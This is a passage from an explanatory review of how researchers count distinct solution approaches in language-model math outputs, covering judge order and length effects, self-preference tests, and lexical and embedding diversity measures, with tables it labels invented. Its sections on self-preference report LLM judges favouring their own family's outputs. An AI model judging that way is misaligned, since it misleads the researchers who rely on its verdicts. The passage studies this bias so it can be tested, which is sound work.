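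The last difference suggests that order could matter more for approaches than for programs. If program A gives the same outputs as B, and B the same as C, then A gives the same outputs as C, so a judge that made no mistakes would produce the same groups in any order. But a solution can share an approach with a second, and the second with a third, without the first and third sharing one, as the earlier example of three solutions to a quadratic showed. Even reasonable verdicts can therefore give different groups in different orders.

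Letting the judge revise its early groups may reduce the effect of order. In *LLM-MemCluster*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a model sort thousands of short texts by topic, one at a time. The model sees the list of existing labels and can merge any that prove too narrow as it goes. Over five random orders, the adjusted Rand index against the correct topics had a standard deviation below 5 points on all six datasets. The number of topics could vary more or less than that.

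### Evidence on length

Longer inputs may make order effects worse. *The Order Effect* (Guan, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two older models. When the models judged whether two sentences had the same meaning, swapping the sentences changed the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by less than 3%. When they chose the better of two much longer answers, swapping the answers lowered the score by about 4% to 15%. Guan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to length, but choosing the better answer is also a harder task.

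Tiwari found that length had little effect on quality scores. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.09 for LLaMA and −0.11 for Qwen, compared with 0.16 for the human raters. Controlling for length barely changed how well either judge agreed with people. But the longest answer had only 365 characters, roughly a short paragraph, and a judge that scores such answers well may still miss the main idea in several pages of mathematics.

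Petrov and colleagues used more relevant texts in their subset test and found that full solutions gave less stable groups than summaries. But a summary differs from the full solution in content as well as length, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of length either.

Any effect of length would matter most when comparing models that write at different lengths. Petrov and colleagues had a language model shorten each proof as much as possible without changing the argument. On average, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's original proofs were 1.43 times as long as the shortened versions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's were 3.51 times as long. If a judge tends to put long-winded solutions in groups of their own, Gemini will seem to use more approaches than it does.

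Some prompts try to prevent these effects. *FlowBalance* uses a model to summarise each solution and tells it to ignore response length and the order of equivalent calculations. Lee and colleagues tell their judge to ignore the level of detail. Similar instructions did not reliably help in Chen and colleagues' experiment, so it is safer to test whether an instruction works.

### A test to run on any judge

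The test below changes a set of solutions in ways that should have a known effect on the count. It needs about 40 problems, each with a saved set of six to eight correct solutions.

1. Run the judge five times on each unchanged set. Differences between these runs are the judge's own noise.
2. Shuffle the set into five random orders and run the judge once on each.
3. Pad one solution and return it to its place. Restate the problem, write out more of the algebra and check the answer, but don't add a second method. Run the judge five times.
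4. Insert a paraphrase of a solution already in the set, and run the judge five times. Then do the same with an exact copy in place of the paraphrase. The copy shows the effect of having one more solution, and any further change with the paraphrase comes from the wording.
5. Insert a solution whose approach is clearly new to the set, and run the judge five times.
6. Subtract the average count for the unchanged set from the average for each altered version. Also record which group the altered or added solution joined.

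The count should stay the same in steps 2 to 4 and rise by exactly one in step 5. Without step 5, a judge that always reported one approach would pass. A person should confirm that the padded and paraphrased solutions keep the original approach and that the new approach differs from the others, which means reading 120 solutions. The test needs 1,200 judge calls, which would cost about $6 at the half a cent per call that Lee and colleagues paid.

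The following result is invented and uses the six solutions to a quadratic from the first section. Three use the quadratic formula, two factor and one completes the square, so the correct count is three approaches. The solution with a new approach plots the parabola.

| Version | Counts in five runs | Average | Change | Correct change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3, 3, 4, 3, 3 | 3.2 | | |
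| Shuffled | 3, 3, 3, 4, 3 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| One formula solution padded | 4, 4, 3, 4, 4 | 3.8 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Copy of a factoring solution added | 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Paraphrase of the same solution added | 3, 4, 3, 3, 4 | 3.4 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Graphical solution added | 4, 3, 3, 4, 3 | 3.4 | +0.2 | +1 |

Shuffling the solutions did not change the average count. Padding one raised the average by 0.6, and in the recorded groups the padded solution was usually alone. Adding the graphical solution should have raised the count by one, but in three of the five runs the judge then put factoring and completing the square in the same group.

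One problem is not enough to establish any of this. The count was four in one unchanged run and in four padded runs. If padding had no effect, random variation would still produce a difference at least this large, in this direction, about one time in ten. Averaging the change over all 40 problems reduces this noise.

Even a small effect of length can matter. Suppose padding makes the judge 5 percentage points more likely to wrongly put a solution in a group of its own, and 80% of one model's solutions are long, compared with 40% of another's. The share of solutions wrongly grouped alone will then be 2 percentage points higher for the first model. That raises its cov@16 by 0.02 × 16 = 0.32 relative to the second model's, which is more than half the drop that Lee and colleagues report after RLVR training.

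The test needs small adjustments for other grouping procedures. If the judge works from summaries, the researcher should pad the full solution and summarise it again, because the summariser may remove the padding. If the judge groups solutions in chunks, a full shuffle also changes which solutions share a chunk. Shuffling only within chunks avoids this in the first pass. For cov@16, it is also worth drawing several random sets of 16 from the 64 solutions and having the judge group each one. If their average count differs from the formula's result by more than noise would explain, the size or mix of the set is affecting the judge.

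If order affects the count, averaging over several shuffles makes the count less dependent on any one order. Averaging won't correct a tendency to put long solutions in groups of their own, because that tendency can appear in every order. Shortening all the solutions to a similar length before grouping might correct it, and the researcher can check by repeating the padding step.

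## Testing for self-preference and dependence on the choice of judge

A researcher can also test the counts by giving the same solutions to different judges, instead of changing the solutions as in the previous section. Two judges may give different counts because one more readily merges solutions into a single approach, regardless of who wrote them. The counts may also differ because one judge belongs to the same model family as the model that wrote the solutions. A judge shows self-preference if it treats its own family's output more favourably than other raters do.

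Self-preference is easy to picture when a judge awards marks. A judge of approaches awards none, so any favouritism has to work through the groups and labels it assigns:

- When it groups solutions, it might draw finer distinctions among its own family's solutions and so raise that family's count.
- When it helps to choose problems, it might accept its own plans as distinct where people would call them the same.
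- When it matches solutions to a list of human approaches, it might match its own family's wording more readily.

It is unclear whether self-preference would lead a judge to sort solutions into more approaches or fewer. If a judge is familiar with a style, differences in wording might affect its grouping less, so it might merge solutions that another judge would split. A test should therefore look for an effect in either direction.

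### Plans judged by the model that wrote them

Lee and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on the last stage of their problem filter, where a judge decides whether a problem has enough distinct plans. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 each wrote plans, and each judged both sets. The researchers scored the decisions against human labels using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Plans written by | Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
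|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 0.980 | 0.857 | 0.914 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.938 | 0.804 | 0.865 | 3 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.865 | 0.804 | 0.833 | 7 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.2 | 0.930 | 0.714 | 0.808 | 3 | 16 |

The last two columns are a reconstruction. The smallest number of positive cases that reproduces all four recall figures is 56, which also reproduces the precision and F1 figures. Lee and colleagues describe a validation set of only 50 problems, so the judges probably evaluated some problems more than once.

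Each set of plans gets a higher F1 when the model that wrote it is also the judge. This hints at self-preference, but the gap for Claude's plans is a single decision, with 18 errors when Claude is the judge and 19 when GPT-5.2 is. The gap for GPT-5.2's plans is five decisions, with 9 errors when GPT-5.2 is the judge and 14 when Claude is.

A higher F1 also means closer agreement with people, whereas a judge that favoured its own plans would wrongly accept more of them. Claude wrongly accepted more plans than GPT-5.2 did, both among Claude's own plans (7 against 3) and among GPT-5.2's (3 against 1), so the simplest explanation is that Claude is the more lenient judge.

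GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected Claude's plans 16 times, twice as often as its own, and this is the only figure that looks like bias. It may instead result from the labelling. Both sets of plans have the same number of positive cases, which suggests that people labelled the problems rather than each set of plans. If a problem has three approaches but Claude's plans cover only two, a judge that correctly rejects those plans would be counted as wrong.

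There was also no judge from a third model family to assess either set neutrally. Lee and colleagues conclude that swapping the judge makes only a marginal difference. Their figures are consistent with that conclusion but neither establish self-preference nor rule it out. Who wrote the plans mattered more than who judged them, at least for GPT-5.2, whose F1 was 0.106 lower when judging Claude's plans than when judging its own.

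### The same solutions under two judges

Lee and colleagues also had both judges group the same solutions from five versions of Qwen2.5-3B. One is the base model, and another was trained with ordinary RLVR using GRPO. The other three were trained with extra rewards for varied embeddings (DQO), varied wording (DIVER-TD) or varied equations (DIVER-ED). The table gives cov@16 for each version.

| Version | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Difference |
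|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.302 | 2.129 | +0.173 |
| GRPO | 1.786 | 1.791 | −0.005 |
| DQO | 1.853 | 1.766 | +0.087 |
| DIVER-TD | 1.519 | 1.756 | −0.237 |
| DIVER-ED | 1.884 | 1.712 | +0.172 |

These differences come from how the two judges group solutions and from run-to-run noise in each judge's output. Ordinary self-preference can't explain them, because no model from either judge's family generated any of the solutions.

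Both judges rank the base model first, but they rank the trained versions differently. GPT-5.2 rates DIVER-ED the best of the four trained versions, while Claude rates it the worst. The judges agree on the order of only two of the six possible pairs of trained versions. GPT-5.2's scores for the four span a range of 0.37 and Claude's span 0.08, although the two judges' averages are almost identical (1.761 and 1.756).

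The two judges disagree most over DIVER-TD, the version with a reward for varied wording. Claude may be splitting solutions that differ only in wording, or GPT-5.2 may be merging some that really differ. The human labels can't settle this because they cover only base models. A small difference between the judges would be enough to produce the gap. If Claude put a solution in a group of its own just 1.5 percentage points more often than GPT-5.2 did, Claude's cov@16 would be 0.24 higher.

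The order of the trained versions was never secure, even with one judge. Lee and colleagues repeated each training method with three random seeds and had GPT-5.2 group the results:

| Method | Mean cov@16 | Standard deviation over seeds |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.707 | 0.091 |
| DQO | 1.690 | 0.141 |
| DIVER-TD | 1.613 | 0.088 |
| DIVER-ED | 1.753 | 0.124 |

The means differ by at most 0.14, about as much as a single method varies from seed to seed. Ranking DIVER-ED above DIVER-TD based on the original GPT-5.2 column would mean relying on one training run of each and one judge.

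Two conclusions hold with either judge. First, every trained version uses fewer approaches than the base model, by at least 0.42 in GPT-5.2's counts and 0.34 in Claude's. In GPT-5.2's counts, the base model is also more than four standard deviations above each method's mean over seeds. Second, none of the three extra rewards clearly preserves more approaches than plain GRPO. DQO and DIVER-ED are slightly ahead of GRPO in GPT-5.2's counts, but by less than the variation between seeds, and all three are behind it in Claude's.

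The size of the loss is less consistent across judges. Cov@16 falls by 0.52 from the base model to GRPO with GPT-5.2 as judge and by 0.34 with Claude. With a third judge, Qwen3.5-35B, it falls by 0.33, from 2.031 to 1.702. The loss is therefore about a third of an approach with two of the three judges, and the headline figure comes from GPT-5.2, which gave the largest loss.

The Qwen judge is also the only one of the three from the same family as the model that wrote the solutions. It gave the lowest counts for both versions, so it did not obviously divide its own family's solutions more finely. But it may merge approaches more than the other judges do, regardless of which model wrote the solutions. Testing this would require its counts for solutions from another family.

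### Coders that label their own family's solutions

Self-preference could have affected the ranking of models in the study by Yang and colleagues. One of the two coders, GPT-5.4, labelled its own solutions, and the other, Gemini 3.1 Flash, labelled those of a larger Gemini model. Neither coder was from the same family as DeepSeek or Claude. A biased coder could raise a model's total by accepting a flawed solution as valid, calling a known approach new, or splitting one approach into several entries in the list.

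Using coders from two model families guarded against self-preference. If GPT-5.4 favoured one of its own solutions and Gemini did not, their labels would differ and a person would decide. Favouritism could pass unnoticed only if both coders shared it, and the human check of agreed labels covered some of those cases. The coders agreed on whether a solution was valid 93.9% of the time, and people confirmed all but one of the 267 agreed validity labels they sampled. The two coders therefore seem to have rarely passed the same flawed solution.

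The check of approach labels is less reassuring. People chose a different approach for about 40 of the 261 agreed labels they reviewed, and the published figure doesn't separate the four models. These disagreements would have little effect on the ranking if they were spread evenly across the models, but if they were mostly cases where people merged GPT or Gemini solutions that the coders had kept apart, the totals for those two models would be too high.

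Splitting the sample by model would help only a little. With about 65 labels per model, two models' agreement rates would have to differ by about 12 percentage points to stand out from chance. It would be more useful to record whether each correction added an approach to the model's total or removed one.

The paper's worked example of a disagreement goes against self-preference. The example is the Gemini solution that the human reviewers credited with more mathematical creativity. The GPT coder had called this solution new, while the Gemini coder had assigned it to a known approach. This is only one case, chosen to illustrate how people settled disagreements.

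Human reviewers can also favor some models over others. The paper's sample solution records include the name of the model that wrote each solution. If reviewers saw the name, which would have been easy to hide, their expectations about the model could have influenced their decisions.

This matters most when the totals are close. DeepSeek's total is only one approach higher than GPT-5.4's, so changing one or two labels could reverse their order. Of the two, only GPT-5.4 had itself as a coder. Gemini leads DeepSeek by 32 approaches, and Claude trails GPT-5.4 by 41. Only a strong and consistent bias could create gaps that large after human review.

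### Self-preference in judgments of quality

The best evidence on self-preference comes from studies of judges that rate quality, a different task from grouping solutions. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether self-preference persists when the criteria are objective. In one experiment, they asked judges whether a program would pass a particular test, then compared the verdict with the known result. The experiment used 5,685 tests from 177 programming problems, and the same twelve models wrote the programs and judged them.

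A judge's error rate is the share of failed tests that it wrongly marked as passed. The self-preference ratio divides this rate for the judge's own programs by its average rate for programs from other model families, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Most of the twelve judges had a ratio significantly above 1. The ratio was about 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5, but 0.83 for Qwen3-235B.

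GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time, so its ratio compares small error rates. Strong programmers also make subtler mistakes, which any judge would find harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues controlled for this by comparing only programs that the twelve judges as a group found about equally hard to assess. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three hardest difficulty bands. GPT-oss-120B's fell from 6 to 1.1 in the hardest band, with an interval that includes 1. Difficulty can therefore explain much of GPT-oss-120B's apparent self-preference but little of GPT-5's.

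They also examined answers to medical questions, where the criteria are more subjective and the reference was a majority vote of five models. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 gave itself over 4 points more than expected from its usual strictness. The two Llama judges were less likely to overrate themselves than to overrate unrelated models.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Twelve combinations paired a judge with responses from its own model or family, and in nine of them the judge favoured those responses by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points relative to annotators and unrelated judges. Judges did not always favour their own family. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0. On average, the effect was largest for overall quality and naturalness (over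 5 points each) and smallest for safety (1.7).

Deciding whether two solutions share a main idea is also partly subjective, as disagreements between human annotators show. That is a reason to test for self-preference, but these percentages can't be carried over to counts. A judge that groups solutions doesn't pick a winner, as it does when choosing between two responses, and it has no obvious reason to think that more groups would be better. Any bias would more likely come from familiarity with a style, and Pombal and colleagues did find that self-preference is associated with a judge's ability to recognise its own output.

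*PRIMEAPE* also suggests that agreement between judges from different companies is limited evidence that they are right. The five judges closest to the human labels agreed more with one another (a kappa of 0.46) than with those labels (0.28). When one of the five was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time. The labels may explain part of the low agreement with people, since only one annotator labelled each pair before a reviewer checked it. But judges from the same family agreed with each other hardly more than judges from different families (0.30 against 0.29). Using a second judge from another company therefore protects against self-preference but does not make its errors independent of the first judge's. GPT-5.2 and Claude could both be over-splitting the base model's untidier solutions.

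Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges reduced self-preference without removing it, and Mikhailov and colleagues found that a vote did no better than the best single judge. Voting can also produce inconsistent groups. If three judges vote on each pair of solutions, the majority verdicts can contradict one another even though each judge's own groups are consistent. Reporting each judge's count separately avoids this problem and shows readers how much the judges differ.

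### A crossed test

A direct test would have several judges group solutions from several models, including the judges' own families. Pombal and colleagues used this layout for quality scores. For counts, it could work as follows:

1. Choose judges from three families. Collect solutions from a model in each family and from a fourth model unrelated to any judge.
2. For each of 150 problems, draw 16 correct solutions from each model and remove anything that names the author.
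3. Have every judge group every set with the same prompt.
4. For 40 of the problems, have two people group the same sets without knowing which model wrote them.
5. Subtract the human count from each judge's count to get a signed error, and average it for each combination of judge and model.

The table shows an invented result.

| Judge | GPT solutions | Claude solutions | Gemini solutions | DeepSeek solutions |
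|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Claude | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Gemini | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The GPT judge overcounts approaches in all the solutions, so its overcounting is not self-preference. The Gemini judge's error is 0.2 higher for Gemini solutions than for DeepSeek solutions, but this is not self-preference either, because the other judges' errors rise by the same amount. Something about the Gemini solutions leads every judge to split them into more approaches.

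The estimate of a judge's self-preference is its error on its own family's solutions minus its error on the unrelated model's solutions, less the same difference for the other judges. Only the GPT judge's error differs for its own family. It is 0.3 approaches per problem higher for GPT solutions than for DeepSeek solutions, while the other two judges' errors show no difference between the two, so the estimate of self-preference is 0.3.

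This estimate doesn't require the human counts. Two judges that group the same set have the same human count subtracted from their results, so it cancels in the comparison. A researcher can therefore run this part of the test on all 150 problems. That takes 1,800 groupings, or 5,400 calls with chunks of eight, which would cost about $28 at the price per call that Lee and colleagues paid. If the standard deviation of the estimate across problems were 1, the margin of error would be about 0.16 with 150 problems and 0.31 with 40.

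Human labels are still necessary, partly to find out which judge is wrong. If the GPT judge finds 0.3 more approaches in GPT solutions than the other judges' counts would suggest, it may be counting one approach as several, or it may be detecting real differences that the others miss. In the invented table, its error on those solutions is +0.6, so it is overcounting. If its error had been zero there and −0.3 on other models' solutions, the same estimate would have meant that the GPT judge was most accurate on its own family.

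The other reason is that models differ in how many approaches they use. Suppose the GPT judge misses 10% of all approaches after the first and the Claude judge misses 30%, whoever wrote the solutions. GPT's solutions contain three approaches per problem and DeepSeek's contain two. The GPT judge's errors are −0.2 for GPT's solutions and −0.1 for DeepSeek's, and the Claude judge's are −0.6 and −0.3. By the calculation above, the GPT judge seems to favour its own family by 0.2, although it treats both models alike. Comparing only sets in which people found the same number of approaches removes this effect, much as the difficulty bands did for the programming tests.

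Labelling takes the most time. With four models instead of two, it takes about 85 hours per annotator, twice as long as in the earlier test of the count.

If the test finds self-preference, a second test can show whether wording causes it. An unrelated model rewrites all the solutions in one plain style, a person checks a sample to confirm that the approaches are unchanged, and the judges group the solutions again. If the effect disappears, the judge was reacting to its family's style, and rewriting every solution before grouping would be a practical remedy. If the effect remains, it is safer to use a judge from a family outside the comparison.

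## Lexical, embedding and structural measures as alternatives

Running a language model judge costs money, and checking it requires human labels. Many researchers avoid both by calculating diversity directly from the text of the solutions. This costs little, and most of these measures give the same result every time. But they return a distance between two solutions or a score for a set, so they are useful for counting approaches only if the score rises with the number of approaches.

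### Words, equations and openings

The simplest measure compares runs of n consecutive words, called n-grams. If G(A) and G(B) are the n-grams in two solutions, the Jaccard distance between the solutions is

1 − |G(A) ∩ G(B)| / |G(A) ∪ G(B)|.

It is 0 if the solutions have all their n-grams in common and 1 if they have none in common. Lee and colleagues mainly use bigrams (n = 2), which tracked approaches better than runs of three or four words. Take three short solutions to the quadratic from the first section:

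- A: We solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0. The quadratic formula gives x = (5 ± 1)/2. The roots are 2 and 3.
- B: Put a = 1, b = −5 and c = 6 into the quadratic formula. This leaves (5 ± 1)/2, so x is 3 or 2.
- C: We solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Factoring gives (x − 2)(x − 3). The roots are 2 and 3.

B is a paraphrase of A, and C uses a new approach. Splitting the texts at spaces and ignoring capitals, commas and full stops gives 23 bigrams for A, 25 for B and 21 for C. A and B have 44 distinct bigrams between them and share only four, such as "quadratic formula", so their distance is 1 − 4/44 = 0.91. A and C have 31 and share 13, so their distance is 1 − 13/31 = 0.58. By this measure, the paraphrase is much farther from A than the new approach is.

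All 13 bigrams that A and C share come from their first and last sentences. Without those sentences, the distance from A to C rises to 1 and the distance from A to B is 0.86, so A is correctly placed closer to B than to C. In real solutions, the shared setup is harder to find and remove.

Self-BLEU also compares n-grams, but for a whole set at once. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how much of a text's wording also occurs in a group of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each of the N solutions with all the others as references and takes the average:

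Self-BLEU(S) = (1/N) Σ BLEU(sᵢ, all solutions in S except sᵢ).

Researchers report 1 − Self-BLEU so that a higher figure means more variety. A solution gets a high BLEU score if even one of the other solutions is a near-copy of it. A set of two exact copies of A and two of C therefore gets a diversity of 0, the same as four copies of A.

Another measure uses only equations, dividing the number of different equations in a set by the total number. It can detect a change in the algebra that a bigram count would miss among the words, but it also counts a rearranged equation as new.

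Orney and colleagues look at where solutions diverge by arranging several rollouts for one problem in a tree, where two rollouts share a branch until the first token that differs. They count the branches at each position. Rollouts from a model trained with their method split much earlier than those from a model trained with ordinary GRPO, though both models reached a similar number of branches later on. Orney and colleagues interpret early splitting as a sign that the model commits to different strategies.

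That interpretation is doubtful, because any difference in wording causes a split. Two rollouts that begin "We solve" and "Let us solve" are on separate branches from the first word, even if every later line is identical. A model whose opening word varies more would produce earlier splits without using more approaches.

The table gives all three measures for the short solutions, counting anything with an equals sign as an equation.

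| Pair | Same approach? | Bigram distance | Share of equations that are different | First word that differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | 0.91 | 5 of 5 | 1st |
| A and C | No | 0.58 | 2 of 3 | 10th |

Every measure gets the order wrong. The example is contrived to produce this failure, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

### Embeddings

An embedding model should give similar lists of numbers to texts with similar meanings. The cosine distance between two solutions with embeddings u and v is

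1 − (u · v)/(|u| |v|).

It can recognise that "the roots are" and "the solutions are" mean the same thing, although the two phrases have no bigram in common.

The usual score for a set is the average distance over all pairs. Two other scores start from a matrix of cosine similarities, where each similarity is 1 minus the distance. One of them, the log-determinant, is the logarithm of the matrix's determinant. It grows as the embeddings point in more independent directions. If two solutions have identical embeddings, the determinant is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity, so DQO, a training method that rewards this score, adds a small constant to the matrix's diagonal.

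The Vendi score divides the n × n similarity matrix by n, finds its eigenvalues λᵢ and calculates

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) defines its measure as an effective number, meaning that a set with a score of m is as diverse as m completely dissimilar items. For example, suppose four solutions form two pairs, with identical solutions within each pair and nothing in common between the pairs. The eigenvalues of the normalized similarity matrix are then 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, and the score is 2.

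This does not reliably count approaches, because correct solutions to the same problem are never completely dissimilar. *Reasoning Path Divergence* reports that cosine distances between full solutions, for 8,986 pairs from 100 problems, are heavily concentrated between 0 and 0.04. The next table uses invented distances in that range for sets of four solutions.

| Four solutions | Average distance | Log-determinant | Vendi score |
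|---|---|---|---|
| One approach, every distance 0.01 | 0.010 | −12.4 | 1.05 |
| Two approaches, 0.01 within each and 0.03 between them | 0.023 | −10.8 | 1.11 |
| Four approaches, every distance 0.03 | 0.030 | −9.2 | 1.14 |
| One approach reworded, every distance 0.04 | 0.040 | −8.3 | 1.18 |

In the first three rows, all three scores rise with the number of approaches, but a Vendi score of 1.14 for four approaches can't be read as a count. In the last row, rewording has increased the distances slightly more than a change of approach would, and all three scores are higher for one approach than for four.

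The choice of formula does matter for other kinds of text. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based diversity measures on simulated data and on sentences from Wikipedia. Each test used a series of five datasets of 10,000 items that differed in only one property: the number of topics, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how far apart the topics were. They checked whether each measure put the five datasets in the right order.

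The log-determinant ranked the simulated data perfectly by how far apart the groups were, but for real sentences its correlation with the true order was only 0.24. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, had an average correlation about half as high on real text as on simulated data. The Vendi score did better on the real sentences, with an average correlation of 0.77, and the best measure reached 0.88.

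However, a better formula can't correct an embedding that captures the wrong thing. When Su and colleagues switched to an embedding model trained on writing style, the measures no longer captured differences in topic. General embedding models are not trained to distinguish mathematical approaches, and two ways of solving a quadratic are much more similar than two Wikipedia topics.

### Comparing steps

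Reasoning Path Divergence (RPD) tries to remove the wording before it measures anything. A language model first summarises each solution in three to five steps, under instructions to describe the method and leave out the particular numbers. An embedding model then encodes each step. For every step aᵢ in the shorter summary, the procedure finds the closest step bⱼ in the longer one. The distance is the average over the m steps of the shorter summary:

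D = (1/m) Σᵢ minⱼ (1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)).

A measure should place a solution close to the original if it does the same things in a different order or in more detail, and farther away if its central step is different.

Whether the average distance reflects a new step depends on which summary contains that step. Suppose the shorter summary has three steps. Two have matches at a distance of 0.05 and the third is new, with its nearest match at 0.50, so the average is 0.20. If instead all three have matches at 0.05 and the new step is a fourth one in the longer summary, the average is 0.05 however unusual the new step is, because the formula averages only over the shorter summary's steps. When both summaries have the same number of steps, the result can depend on which solution comes first.

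RPD also takes more compute than the other measures because it needs a language model call for each solution. A different summary can also change the result.

### Tests against human labels

Lee and colleagues compared bigram distance and cosine distance with the human labels on their 80 pairs. Both measures gave large distances for some pairs that share an approach and small distances for some that don't. The researchers traced these errors to shared setup and paraphrasing, the two problems in the example above.

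Shared setup was measured by taking each word in a solution, finding the share of correct solutions to the same problem that contain it, and averaging over all the words. The median across problems was 61.2%, so on a typical problem the average word of a solution appeared in about three-fifths of the correct solutions. This measure tends to overstate shared setup, because it includes words like "the" and symbols like "=", and counts each solution towards its own overlap.

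They then split the problems at the median overlap. Both measures were much worse at separating the human-labelled pairs on the high-overlap problems. The set has only 20 problems, so each half contains about 40 pairs. High overlap may also indicate that the approaches themselves are similar, which would make the pairs harder for any method to separate.

In the second experiment, the researchers paraphrased solutions at two levels without changing the approach. The first level changed only local wording and notation, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0. The second also changed the presentation, for instance from a wordy style to a compact one. Local changes alone pushed pairs with the same approach farther apart than pairs with different approaches, and changing the presentation added little.

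This test is deliberately severe because it compares rewritten pairs that share an approach with original pairs that don't, so only the same-approach pairs have the extra variation in wording. In an ordinary batch, rewording would increase the distance within both kinds of pair. The experiment shows that wording can affect distance more than a change of approach does, which matters most when comparing two models that write differently, or one model before and after training.

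The embedding-based grouping in *The Illusion of Diversity* (see the section on human labels) agreed well with mathematicians' labels, which is evidence that embeddings can do better. The grouping relied on an adjustable distance threshold, which a raw average distance lacks.

### The ranking test

Eighty pairs are too few to compare many measures, so Lee and colleagues ran a larger test with their GPT-5.2 judge. Three base models each wrote 32 solutions per problem, and the judge grouped the correct ones by approach. From these groups, they built two sets of four solutions, one with n approaches and the other with n + 1. A measure passed if it gave the second set the higher score. They repeated this 500 times per problem, and random guessing would pass half the time.

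The test had three tiers: one approach against two, two against three, and three against four. It covered bigram distance, Self-BLEU, cosine distance, distinct equations and RPD. The measures generally did well in the first tier but much worse in the second and third. Fewer problems had enough approaches for the higher tiers, so, depending on the model, the first tier had 102 to 178 problems and the third had 57 to 60.

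The researchers conclude that the measures detect coarse contrasts but struggle with finer ones. This describes the results fairly, but some of the drop comes from how the sets are built. The four solutions in a set make six pairs, and the tiers vary widely in how much they change the number of pairs with different approaches. The last column of the table shows how often a hypothetical measure would pass if it averaged the distances over the six pairs. Its distances average one standard deviation more for pairs with different approaches than for pairs with the same approach, and the noise is independent for each pair.

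| Tier | Approaches in the first set | Approaches in the second set | Pairs with different approaches | Invented measure passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 solutions of one | 2 + 2 | 0, then 4 | 88% |
| 2 | 2 + 2 | 2 + 1 + 1 | 4, then 5 | 61% |
| 3 | 2 + 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 5, then 6 | 61% |

The invented measure is equally sensitive to approaches in every tier, yet its score falls from 88% to 61%. A similar fall in the real results therefore does not prove that a measure has stopped responding to approaches and is tracking wording instead. Such a fall is still a serious practical weakness, because the trained and untrained models in the study differed by only about half an approach per problem.

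Lee and colleagues also tested the distances directly on pairs, checking whether each measure gave a larger distance to a pair with different approaches than to a pair with the same approach. Of the three measures, bigram distance did best for two of the three models, and cosine distance did worst for all three models. RPD did not beat simple bigram overlap, despite its summaries and step-by-step comparison. The results varied considerably from problem to problem.

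Several checks gave the same pattern:

- Four other embedding models, two for general text and two for code, did not rescue cosine distance in the second and third tiers.
- Sets of six solutions gave similar results to sets of four.
- On the harder OlympiadBench problems, with solutions from one of the three models, the measures again did reasonably well in the first tier and much worse in the others.

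The main limit of all these results is that the ranking test treats the judge's groups as correct. If the judge labels 85% of pairs correctly, as it did against the human labels, and errs equally often in both directions, even a perfect measure would pass the pairwise test only about 85% of the time, because some pairs would have the wrong label. But if the judge's errors follow the wording, for example by splitting reworded solutions into separate groups, a bigram measure would get credit for making the same errors.

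Only the test with 80 pairs is independent of the judge, and it covers only bigram and cosine distance. Lee and colleagues provide no comparable human evidence on Self-BLEU, distinct equations or RPD.

### The case for Reasoning Path Divergence

*Reasoning Path Divergence*, which introduced RPD, reports more favourable results. It tested several methods on 100 problems with at least ten solutions each. Each method picked the two most different solutions to each problem, and a Qwen3-14B judge then decided whether the two used different strategies.

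| Method of picking the pair | Pairs judged different |
|---|---|
| RPD | 53% |
| Cosine distance between summaries | 48% |
| A language model choosing from the summaries | 44% |
| Cosine distance between full solutions | 40% |
| Random choice | 27% |

With 100 problems, RPD's lead over random choice is clear, but its 5-point lead over summary embeddings could easily be due to chance. Most of the gain over full-text embeddings may therefore come from summarising the solutions rather than comparing them step by step.

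Correcting for the judge's errors widens RPD's lead over full-text embeddings. At the error rates from the judge's test against human labels, a method that always found a truly different pair would score 82%, and one that never did would score 26%, about what random choice scored. RPD's true success rate would then be (0.53 − 0.26)/(0.82 − 0.26), or 48%, and the rate for full-text embeddings would be 25%.

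One reason for caution is that the same model, Qwen3-14B, wrote the summaries for RPD and judged the results with those summaries in view. A summary that misdescribed a solution could therefore have caused the same error in both RPD and the judge. The judge's standard is also uncertain. A separate check with the same model found that for 58% of the candidate problems, all the solutions followed essentially one strategy. By that standard, no method could succeed on more than about 42% of the problems, so the judge that scored the pairs probably applied a looser one.

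In one of the paper's worked cases, the task is to find the constant term of a sum of two products of polynomials. One solution expands everything and collects terms, while the other multiplies only the constant terms. The cosine distance between the full solutions was 0.015, larger than the distance for only 44% of pairs. The RPD distance was 0.259, larger than for 87%. This illustrates how the summaries can reveal a difference in approach. RPD distances were also spread over a wider range in general, but that is useful only if they reflect differences in approach.

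Models trained on three varied solutions per problem, chosen with RPD, had a pass@16 about 2.8 points higher on average than models trained on one solution for each of three times as many problems.

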